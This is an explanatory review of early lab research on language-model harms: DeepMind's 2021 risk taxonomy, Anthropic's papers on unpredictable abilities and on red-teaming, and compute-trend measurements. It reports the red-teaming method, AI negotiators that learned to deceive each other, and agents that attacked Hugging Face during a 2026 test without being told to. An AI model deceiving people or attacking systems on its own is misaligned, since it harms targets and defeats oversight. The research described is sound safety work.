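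Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the Wall Street Journal had seen an internal email and staff discussions about the move. These are good evidence that Google planned the move and that some employees disliked it, but not that the team's findings have changed. The employees still had reason to worry, because people who look for faults in Google's models would now share a division with people who promote the company's interests to governments.

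## How did DeepMind researchers classify the harms of language models?

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3. On the same day it published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which classified the harms that such models could cause into 21 risks in six areas. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, though a few also had university posts. They included Iason Gabriel and Sean Legassick from the ethics unit.

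The group worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. It collected risks from computer science, linguistics, studies of race and gender, civil society reports, the news and its own experience. It also held workshops at DeepMind to think of harms that nobody had yet seen. The researchers wrote that the public and affected communities should take part in such work, but left this for later.

Rae, Irving and Weidinger of DeepMind explained in *Language modelling at scale* (2021) that documenting a model's failures helps researchers see how it could do harm. DeepMind's language model Gopher repeated itself, reproduced stereotypes and gave wrong answers with confidence. In one conversation it was wrong about the winner of a tennis tournament and about a famous equation, and replied that it had no doubts. Gopher's technical paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), has separate sections on toxicity and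 bias.

Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, also gave a less flattering explanation, writing that DeepMind had tried to "inoculate itself" against criticism from researchers who were calling on companies to stop building very large language models. DeepMind's researchers had begun the study more than a year before the announcement, so it was more than a late addition to a product launch. But DeepMind published it several months after they had finished, together with a model that outsiders could not use or test.

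### The six areas

| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or correctly infers true information that is private or dangerous | It gives a stranger somebody's home address |
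| Misinformation | The model assigns a high probability to false statements | It tells a driver to use the wrong side of the road |
| Malicious uses | A person deliberately uses the model to do harm | A fraudster has it imitate a victim's relative in emails |
| Human-computer interaction | Conversation leads people to trust the system too much or treat it as human | An anxious user takes a chatbot for a qualified therapist |
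| Automation, access and environment | Widespread use benefits some groups more than others and consumes resources | Customer-service staff spend their days checking a model's answers |

In the first two areas, a model can do harm by working exactly as its developers intended. A language model calculates the probability of a text of *T* words by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it:

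*p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁), with *t* = *T*

Training adjusts a model's weights until its training text has a high probability. If people have often written prejudiced things, a model that fits that text closely will tend to write them too. In one set of tests, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%.

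A model can also reproduce its training data word for word. Researchers estimated that at least 0.1% of the texts they sampled from GPT-2 were direct copies, some containing personal details. A developer can reduce this risk by removing such details from the training data or by using differential privacy. Neither method stops a model from inferring a user's religion or sexual orientation from the user's writing, because it can use patterns in other people's writing. Weidinger and colleagues therefore listed leaking and inferring private information as separate risks, although a victim might not notice the difference.

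Misinformation also arises because nothing in the formula represents whether a statement is true. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat". Removing falsehoods from the training data would help but not solve the problem. Some statements, such as "Obama is president", are also true only at certain times, and the text may not give the date.

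The last three areas depend more on what people do with a model. Users may respond socially to a chatbot that seems human even when they know it is a machine. They may also tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. The economic and environmental effects depend on how many people use the model and for what. Amazon's cloud business claimed that running machine-learning models, rather than training them, accounted for 90% of demand, but in 2021 nobody knew how much energy a widely used language model would need.

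### A wrong answer about a headache

In one of the paper's invented examples, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision. These are symptoms of an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, and the user needs emergency help. The chatbot replies, "No, you are probably just hungover." It could also speak in a confident human voice and call itself a doctor.

If a language model attributes the symptoms of an aneurysm to a hangover, its answer is misinformation. The model may give this answer because people write about hangovers more often than about aneurysms. The developer could connect the model to reliable medical sources or stop it from answering medical questions.

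The voice falls under human-computer interaction harms. In one experiment, people found information more credible when it came from a more human-like chatbot. The company that designed the product could change the voice and remove the claim to be a doctor without altering the model.

A third area, discrimination, may apply if the user writes in a language or dialect that is rare in the training data, because the answer is then more likely to be wrong. To correct this, the developer may need to collect new text with help from people who speak that language. Companies have often had little commercial reason to do so. For example, nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers.

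Improving the model alone could make some harms worse. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it. Suppose that 1,000 people ask each model for medical advice, and that 90% follow the good model but only 1% follow the bad one. Nine people would act on the good model's 10 wrong answers, and five would act on the bad model's 500. However, about 890 people would also follow correct advice from the good model, compared with five from the bad one. Although the argument is a good reason to warn users, it gives little reason to prefer a less accurate model.

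Somebody also has to decide how accurate a medical chatbot must be before anyone may offer it to patients. The researchers thought that many groups should help set such standards, and that in some high-stakes fields perhaps no developer could meet them. A regulator or a hospital is better placed than a developer to say that a system is not good enough.

Even so, the researchers gave developers much of the responsibility, because few outsiders could examine the models and developers often built the products as well. DeepMind took a slightly different view of Gopher. According to a passage quoted in Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2021), the company believed many harms "may be better addressed downstream", for example through further training, monitoring and guidelines for particular uses. This is reasonable for the chatbot's voice but less convincing for gaps in the training data, which a company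 that builds a product on somebody else's model may be unable to see or fill.

### Observed and anticipated harms

The 2021 paper labelled 11 of its risks "observed" and 10 "anticipated". *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version for an academic conference, made this distinction more prominent. It gave evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk, and moved the anticipated ones to separate subsections with less detail. It also merged some risks and split another. Its stated total is still 21, but it has headings for only 20, ten observed and ten anticipated.

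One anticipated harm had clearly occurred by 2022. In 2021 the researchers thought a model might reveal secrets other than personal data. The 2022 version reports that Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, had given out working API keys, the codes software uses to prove it has permission to use a service.

The evidence for moving disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed" was weaker. Weidinger and colleagues cited studies which found that readers could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people. They also cited Liam Porr's GPT-3 blog as a demonstration of "compelling fake news", although Porr had published self-help articles. Both examples show that a model could help a propagandist, but neither shows that a propagandist had used one successfully.

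Other risks stayed in the "anticipated" group despite similar evidence. In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote false reports about computer security threats and expert analysts believed them, but the 2022 version classed harm to cybersecurity as anticipated.

The only risk in human-computer interaction that the researchers classified as "observed" was that assistants with female names and voices reinforce the idea that women should serve. They had good evidence of this from voice assistants, including a study of five South Korean products, but most such assistants did not use language models at the time, and one of the articles cited dates from 2007. The paper's definition of "observed" required evidence from language models, so this risk should probably have been "anticipated". The researchers also moved unequal access to the technology from "observed" to "anticipated", but gave no evidence that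 access had become more equal.

A harm could also count as "observed" without a victim. Medical practitioners testing a chatbot based on GPT-3 asked whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it answered, "I think you should." A developer has good reason to act on such a result before anyone is hurt, but readers can learn little from the label about how often people are harmed.

### Remedies with side effects

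Rae and colleagues warned that concentrating on one risk can make others worse, as DeepMind researchers had already found. In "Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues examined ways to make a model produce less toxic text, such as insults, threats and hate speech, including filtering the training data and filtering the model's output. These methods reduced toxicity as measured by software, but they also made the model worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups.

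The software that recognises toxic text is part of the cause, because it wrongly flags harmless writing in African American English more often than in standard American English. If, for example, it flags 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% in African American English, a developer who deletes every flagged post loses five times the share of harmless posts in African American English. The model then has less text from which to learn a dialect that was already rare in its training data.

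Refusing to discuss sensitive subjects can also do harm. A chatbot that says nothing about the Holocaust avoids writing something hateful, but it doesn't help a pupil who uses it as an encyclopedia to learn about the subject. Whether a word is offensive can depend on who uses it. Many gay people now use "queer" to describe themselves, though it was once widely considered a slur.

For these reasons, the researchers favoured a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Testing the model alone can miss a problem that users have learned to work around. One study found that people in India switch languages according to emotion and context, but may keep to a single language when a tool understands it best. These users may say yes if asked only whether they get useful answers, so Weidinger and colleagues recommended also asking how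 they change what they write to get them. They wanted ethnographers, who observe people in their ordinary surroundings, to help evaluate language models, and cited a study of how police in New Delhi used crime-prediction software.

Existing tests did not measure these harms well enough. In its work on Gopher, DeepMind found that some benchmarks had unclear aims and poorly defined demographic groups. Some harms also appear only across many texts. A single story with a male villain is unremarkable, so a tester would have to read many stories to discover a model's bias against writing female villains. In 2022 DeepMind researchers advised test designers to specify whom a text could harm, in what setting, and whether the harm lies in one text or in a pattern across many.

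Weidinger and other DeepMind researchers developed these ideas into a three-layer evaluation scheme in 2023. The headache chatbot shows how the layers differ:

1. **Capability** concerns what the system produces. Testers could describe symptoms to the chatbot thousands of times and count the dangerous answers.
2. **Human interaction** concerns what happens when people use it. Researchers could study whether users believe the chatbot and put off calling an ambulance.
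3. **Systemic impact** concerns the effects on society, the economy and the environment. Health authorities could investigate whether patients arrive at hospital later once many people use such chatbots.

A product can therefore have a low error rate in the first layer and still be unsafe. The later layers are harder to test because the tests require volunteers, time and the cooperation of other institutions. The third layer mostly can't be tested until the product is in wide use, when withdrawing it may be difficult.

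### Whether to build the models at all

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, covered many of the same harms nine months before DeepMind's paper. Gebru left Google after a dispute over it. The title compares language models to parrots because the models combine words according to probability without understanding them. Bender and her colleagues objected to the energy large models use, and to training data that over-represents dominant groups and locks their current attitudes into the model. They also warned that readers see meaning in fluent text that has none.

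DeepMind's researchers repeatedly cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They borrowed, for instance, its observation that the phrase "women doctors" implies that doctors are normally men. But Bender and her colleagues also asked in their subtitle whether language models can be too big. They wanted developers to consider the environmental and financial costs before building a model, and to select and document its training data instead of taking whatever was on the web.

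Weidinger and colleagues considered only the harms of operating a model. They left out the working conditions of people who label data, the supply chains for hardware and, apart from a brief mention, the energy used in training. Building a model causes these harms even if nobody uses it. According to the 2022 version, training Gopher produced net emissions equivalent to 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back.

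The researchers also left out benefits, and said that a full ethical assessment would have to weigh these against the risks. They therefore could not conclude from their study whether the models were worth building. Still, they wrote that there were "feasible paths to mitigation" for every risk on the list, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about whether any model could be safe enough for some high-stakes uses. They did question particular applications, such as surveillance tools that do harm even when they work perfectly. But DeepMind's employees were unlikely to argue, in a paper that accompanied Gopher, that the company should not have trained it.

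DeepMind offered a technical answer to the concern about energy in its third paper that day. The paper described Retro, a model that looks up relevant passages in a database of 2 trillion words while it writes. According to Kahn, DeepMind said that a version with 7 billion parameters could match GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. Researchers could also see which passages Retro had used, which makes errors and bias easier to trace, though the passages can be false. More efficient training may not reduce total energy use, because developers may respond by training more or larger models. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, known as Jevons paradox after an economist who observed something similar with coal.

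### Missing priorities and missing risks

The researchers did not rank their 21 risks by likelihood or severity. A chatbot with a female name counts as one risk, and so does a program that writes computer viruses. A developer with a limited budget would not know which risk to address first, and could choose the cheapest while claiming to follow the list. Ranking would have been difficult because the severity of a harm depends on how a model is used, and the researchers were mostly studying models without a particular use. They could still have compared risks within a few typical products, such as a medical chatbot and a writing assistant.

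The areas also overlap, as the headache example shows. This helps developers who want to find every cause of a problem, but it makes incidents harder to count, because two people could put the same case in different areas. The difference between misinformation and disinformation, for example, is whether somebody meant to deceive, which outsiders often cannot know.

The most important omission by today's standards is loss of control, in which an AI system does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended and that people struggle to stop. The researchers excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away and referred readers to other work on AI safety. They mentioned an experiment in which two AI systems learned to deceive each other while negotiating, though nobody had designed them to, but they treated this as evidence that a chatbot might manipulate its users.

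The DeepMind researchers had anticipated that language models could be used in cyberattacks. They classified this harm under malicious uses, which they defined by a person's intention to do harm. OpenAI's agents caused a similar harm when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. The researchers had called their list a snapshot that would need updating, and adding this case would require a new mechanism as well as a new example.

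DeepMind's researchers classified harms by cause as well as by content, so they could include job losses, energy use and misplaced trust in a chatbot. Developers now have many taxonomies to choose from. One, included in the Allen Institute for AI's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, divides harmful online content into hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm and exploitation. Those categories help a moderator decide whether to remove a post, but they are less useful for studying the harms that DeepMind's researchers could include.

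## What did Anthropic's first policy research find?

Anthropic's first policy paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), argued that before training a large model, developers can accurately predict its average performance but often cannot predict what it will be able to do. Clark and Ganguli wrote the text with Dario Amodei.

### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

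Researchers measure a language model's average error by its loss. For each word in a text, they take the probability that the model gave to that word and calculate the negative of its logarithm, so words that the model thought unlikely add the most. The loss is the average over a very large collection of text. It falls predictably if developers increase the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power together. For computing power *C*, the loss roughly follows a power law:

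*L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from smaller models. If ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by 10%, the next tenfold increase will cut it by another 10%. A company can therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

Any single task makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so the model can suddenly improve at that task while its overall loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Google's programming models solved a given problem in 6% of their attempts at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought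 only very small gains.

A third example is weaker. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on a test of language understanding on which guessing would score 25%, while the full model scored 60%. But the full model was more than 40 times larger, so these figures do not show how sudden the improvement was.

Anthropic's researchers had the impression, without having counted, that jumps in ability affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They worried that a dangerous ability could appear the same way, and that tests on a small model would then give no warning. This was also a problem for staged release, which used small models to judge the risks of larger ones.

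### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴. If *p* is 30% in a small model, 53% in a larger one and 95% in the largest, the models will score 0.8%, 8% and 81%. These values of *p* are invented, but the scores are close to GPT-3's. A fairly steady improvement can look like a jump when a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

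Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the curves became smooth when they used measures that give partial credit. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they also produced jumps in a large vision model's scores by grading it as harshly as language researchers grade their models, though nobody had claimed that large vision models had emergent abilities.

Other researchers have since found jumps that partial credit does not remove. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), reported that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous measures. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times and changing only the random starting point. One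 task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training.

The probability that a model gave to the correct answer stayed very low, then rose abruptly as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability at once. This is good evidence of a real internal change, though the models were over 400 times smaller than GPT-3 and the jumps came during training rather than between model sizes.

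The dispute is now mostly about how many jumps are real. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and researchers still cannot say which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

Partial credit is useful either way to a developer worried about safety because it can reveal progress before a model succeeds. But it does not remove the practical problem Anthropic described. A program that is almost correct may not run at all, so what people can do with a model can still change suddenly even when its scores improve smoothly. Someone also has to think of a task before measuring performance on it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

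### Abilities that nobody planned

A developer may also not know what a finished model can do, because users can type anything into it. The makers of AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players found they could steer the game to any subject, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

In Anthropic's main experiment, language models predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, a use that its researchers thought nobody should adopt. American courts had used a program called COMPAS for this, and the news organisation ProPublica had found it inaccurate and racially biased. Ganguli and colleagues used ProPublica's data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They gave the models a short description of each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, along with 50 examples of other defendants and what had happened to them,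 and asked whether the person would reoffend within two years.

| | COMPAS | Largest model, race omitted | Largest model, race included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| False alarms about Black defendants, relative to white defendants | 1.92 times | 1.5 times | 2.21 times |

The model produced fewer false alarms (predictions that someone would reoffend who did not) than COMPAS for both groups. With race included, it wrongly flagged 30% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 12.6% of white ones, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The model's two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, not the reported 2.21.) Since the model was also slightly less accurate overall, it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend than COMPAS did.

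The researchers warned that the data contained errors and that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The experiment is still good evidence that a general model can perform a sensitive task its developer never intended. It does little to show that abilities appear suddenly, because accuracy rose with model size and the racial gap widened smoothly in the larger models.

### Why companies build them anyway

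Ganguli and colleagues thought predictable average performance encouraged companies to build models whose specific effects they could not foresee, because investors take less risk when they know roughly how much better a larger model will be. To illustrate this, they had models predict how people would rate films. The error fell steadily as the models grew, and by extending the trend they estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised software. This forecast was a reason not to invest, but a company could make the same calculation for a more promising product.

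Scientific curiosity and prestige were further motives for building large models. A large model helps a company recruit researchers and can serve a country's ambitions. The barriers were cost, a shortage of engineers, unsolved safety problems and the lack of standards for releasing models. Even so, eight other companies or partnerships, in countries including China, Israel and South Korea, had announced models with at least 100 billion parameters by early 2022. The largest model that anyone could download for free was EleutherAI's, with 20 billion parameters.

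The paper proposed five responses:

- Governments should give academics much more computing power. Training a leading model then cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, had cost $5 billion to build.
- Developers should red-team their models and publish their methods and data.
- Companies should try new forms of oversight, such as board members who represent civil society, while governments explore regulation and monitor AI systems.
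- Funders should pay for better testing tools, including software that searches for unknown abilities.
- Researchers should find out how often abilities appear suddenly, and whether anything gives advance warning.

None of these proposals involved training fewer or smaller models. Anthropic could carry out the second one itself, and did so later that year.

### The red-teaming experiment

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States through online work platforms for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Each participant talked with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the participant chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

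The testers did not know which assistant they were talking to. There were four types of assistant, each in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters).

| Type | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one sample conversation | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | It saw 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | About as easy to provoke as the plain model |
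| Rejection sampling | It wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model scored as least harmful | The hardest to provoke overall, but often evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewarded replies that the preference model scored highly | Harder to provoke as size increased; equal to rejection sampling at the largest size |

The prompting result surprised the researchers because prompting had made models less toxic in their earlier tests, which used fixed questions. Tests are apparently harder when people can adapt to the model's answers.

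The main finding, that RLHF made larger models safer, needs more caution because it rests on scores from the preference model, and RLHF had trained the assistants to score well on that same model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they expected good scores by design. The testers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any type of model. All the assistants still produced some harmful replies.

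People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers measured agreement among all the ratings with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If half the attempts had succeeded, 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

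The 38,961 recorded attempts had limited variety. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Many testers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so some repeated easy attempts to save time. Almost half the attempts targeted the largest prompted assistant, because Anthropic needed the data to train its preference model. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Testers sometimes asked about weapons or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether the testers had the expertise to judge the answers.

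### Publishing the attempts

Anthropic published the conversations after filtering out possible personal details. Paying the testers cost at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated the full cost at ten times that or more, which few universities could afford. Other researchers could use the data to build filters or study how models fail.

The same data could train a model to be harmful. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained such a model on posts from an offensive internet forum. Ganguli and colleagues published a list of disadvantages with the data, including bad press for Anthropic, which companies seldom admit to considering. They consulted academics and people at three other companies, most of whom favoured publication. Ganguli and colleagues regretted that there was no neutral forum for making the decision. The review board that Stanford scholars had proposed that May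 would not have filled this gap, because it dealt with access to models, not data.

### Building the models in order to study them

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company founded over safety concerns was building powerful models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it. Access to another company's model through an API would not be enough, because researchers need to examine a model's internal workings and train it further.

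This case depends partly on the 2022 finding that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. Anthropic therefore had a stake in the finding, which is a reason to give more weight to the later work by outsiders that partly supports it.

One objection is that another strong competitor speeds up the race. Anthropic had predicted in its paper that more companies would build ever-larger models and release them despite the possible harm, and it was one of those companies. Several of its founders had worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI and led the training of GPT-3, which encouraged others to build large models.

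Anthropic accepted that the trade-off was difficult, but replied that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the best. To limit the harm, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

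Holding Claude back is evidence of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance of an early product. But Anthropic held it back only until other companies' models had nearly caught up, so the delay could do little to slow a race among the companies. The 2022 papers are weak evidence that safety research needs the most powerful models, because Anthropic's largest model in those studies had less than a third of GPT-3's parameters. The researchers did need models they could retrain, which is a reason to have their own models but not to have the most powerful ones.

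Safety research that depends on frontier models also depends on commercial success. *The Checklist*, a later essay by an Anthropic researcher, lists a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the things that could undermine the company's safety work. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, which was a commitment of this kind.

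### From offensive text to catastrophic risk

In 2023 Anthropic listed both papers under research on "societal impacts", and also reported that language models can follow instructions to reduce bias and stereotyping. The most common subjects in the 2022 sample included discrimination, hate speech and bullying. By 2026 Anthropic's public plans gave more attention to graver dangers. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap covers the theft of models, dangerous uses, models that cause harm on their own, and policy.

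In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers by law to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. In 2022 its researchers had suggested using outside specialists because testers could not judge answers about weapons and chemistry.

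## Why did lab policy researchers measure AI progress?

A government must know which AI models are the most capable before it can require tests of them. In the late 2010s, most governments had no regular way of finding out. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that officials used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard.

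AI developers had better information because they knew how many chips they had used, how long a training run had taken and what the finished model could do, and their staff could ask colleagues elsewhere for missing details. OpenAI's own best-known measurements were technical, but it wrote in 2020 that policymaking would improve if people paid more attention to measuring both the technical qualities of AI systems and their effects on society.

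### Counting the computing power

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and the latest was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Each system had to be fairly well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate.

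Amodei and Hernandez had two methods. They preferred to count the operations a model needs for one training example and multiply by the number of examples and of passes through the data. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step counts as two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is

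1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

When a paper did not give enough detail for this, Amodei and Hernandez worked from the hardware. AlexNet's developers had used two graphics processors for five to six days. Each could do 1.58 trillion operations a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that a third of this capacity went to useful work. This also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two methods agreed less closely for a 2016 project that searched for good network designs, where the hardware method gave a figure 40% higher.

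They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The two figures are consistent, because 300,000 is about 2 to the power 18.2, and 18.2 doublings of 3.4 months take 62 months. AlexNet and AlphaZero were 63 months apart. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law about computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, and 18 months for Moore's law, according to a passage preserved by AI Impacts.)

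OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size is large for a single system but has little effect on the trend. If the true increase were 100,000-fold or 900,000-fold, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

The growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and companies being willing to pay for them, and only partly from better chips. Universities could not keep up. When OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 in a later addendum, it recommended more public funding for academic AI research. It had also suggested to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, that the government create computing clusters where universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems together.

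### The same result for less

AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. The effect of algorithms is harder to measure because researchers usually report higher scores without saying how much compute they took. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) kept the score fixed and calculated how much compute newer designs needed to reach it.

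On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. The researchers used that score as a target and trained newer designs, mostly from public code, until each matched it. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months for seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made training 11 times cheaper.

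The exact figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain and a halving time of about 18 months. They found faster gains in other tasks. In translation, a design from three years later matched an older one with 61 times less compute. For the games Go and Dota 2, they had only comparisons over a year or less, each based on the work of one research group.

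The two trends multiply, because researchers had more compute and could also do more with each unit of it. By 2018 the best design needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown estimated that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold (300,000 × 25). This is roughly how much more compute researchers would have needed to match 2018 abilities with 2012 methods. Compute grew about 11.5-fold per year and efficiency 1.7-fold, for a combined yearly growth of about 19-fold.

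Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative. They had measured the 25-fold gain on image recognition, but some of the largest systems of 2018 played games. They thought the figure was more likely too low than too high, because their method ignores the algorithmic advances that make a new ability possible. This is plausible, but they had not measured those advances.

For policymakers, falling costs matter as much as the size of the largest systems. A model that only a few companies can afford becomes affordable to many others within years, as happened with GPT-2. Measuring how fast costs fall could help a government estimate how long it has to prepare.

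### How long the trend could last

Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, raised the problem that growth at the rate OpenAI had found would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated when this would happen. Enough computing to do 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day cost about $450 on Google's cloud. GPT-3 had needed roughly 3,600 times as much, or at least $1.65 million worth. The trend implied that a training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American laser laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the United States' entire annual output by June 2026. If chips gave twice as much compute per dollar every two years, the cost would pass US output only 11 months later.

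Lohn and Musser also expected chip shortages and trouble coordinating thousands of chips. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, eight times as many as OpenAI had in 2018. It found that the compute used to train them had doubled about every six months since 2010. It also separated out the systems that used the most compute, a group that began with DeepMind's Go program in late 2015. Compute for this group started far above the rest but doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

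Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth than OpenAI either because they included later years or because they treated the largest systems separately. The larger sample does not explain the difference, since they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's, when they looked only at the years OpenAI had covered. They preferred the second explanation but were not confident in it. They had first picked out the large systems by eye, and there were fewer than 20. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for its period but a poor guide to the years that followed.

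| Estimate | Systems | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 15 prominent systems | 3.4 months | 200,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022 | 72 systems of ordinary scale | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2015–2022 | 16 of the largest systems | 9.9 months | 70-fold |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

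The last row comes from *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. It shows the training compute of leading language models growing fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020, while training costs rose 3.5-fold a year. Another Epoch AI page gives a range of four- to sixfold a year for compute. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3, released five years earlier, used about 1,600 times less compute. At the 2018 rate, compute would again have increased about 300,000-fold.

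Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep growing at its old rate, but they were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms and less on "brute-force" methods, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. Companies kept spending, and compute continued to grow far faster than Moore's law. Growth may soon slow for a different reason. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which extending them makes little economic sense.

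### The AI Index

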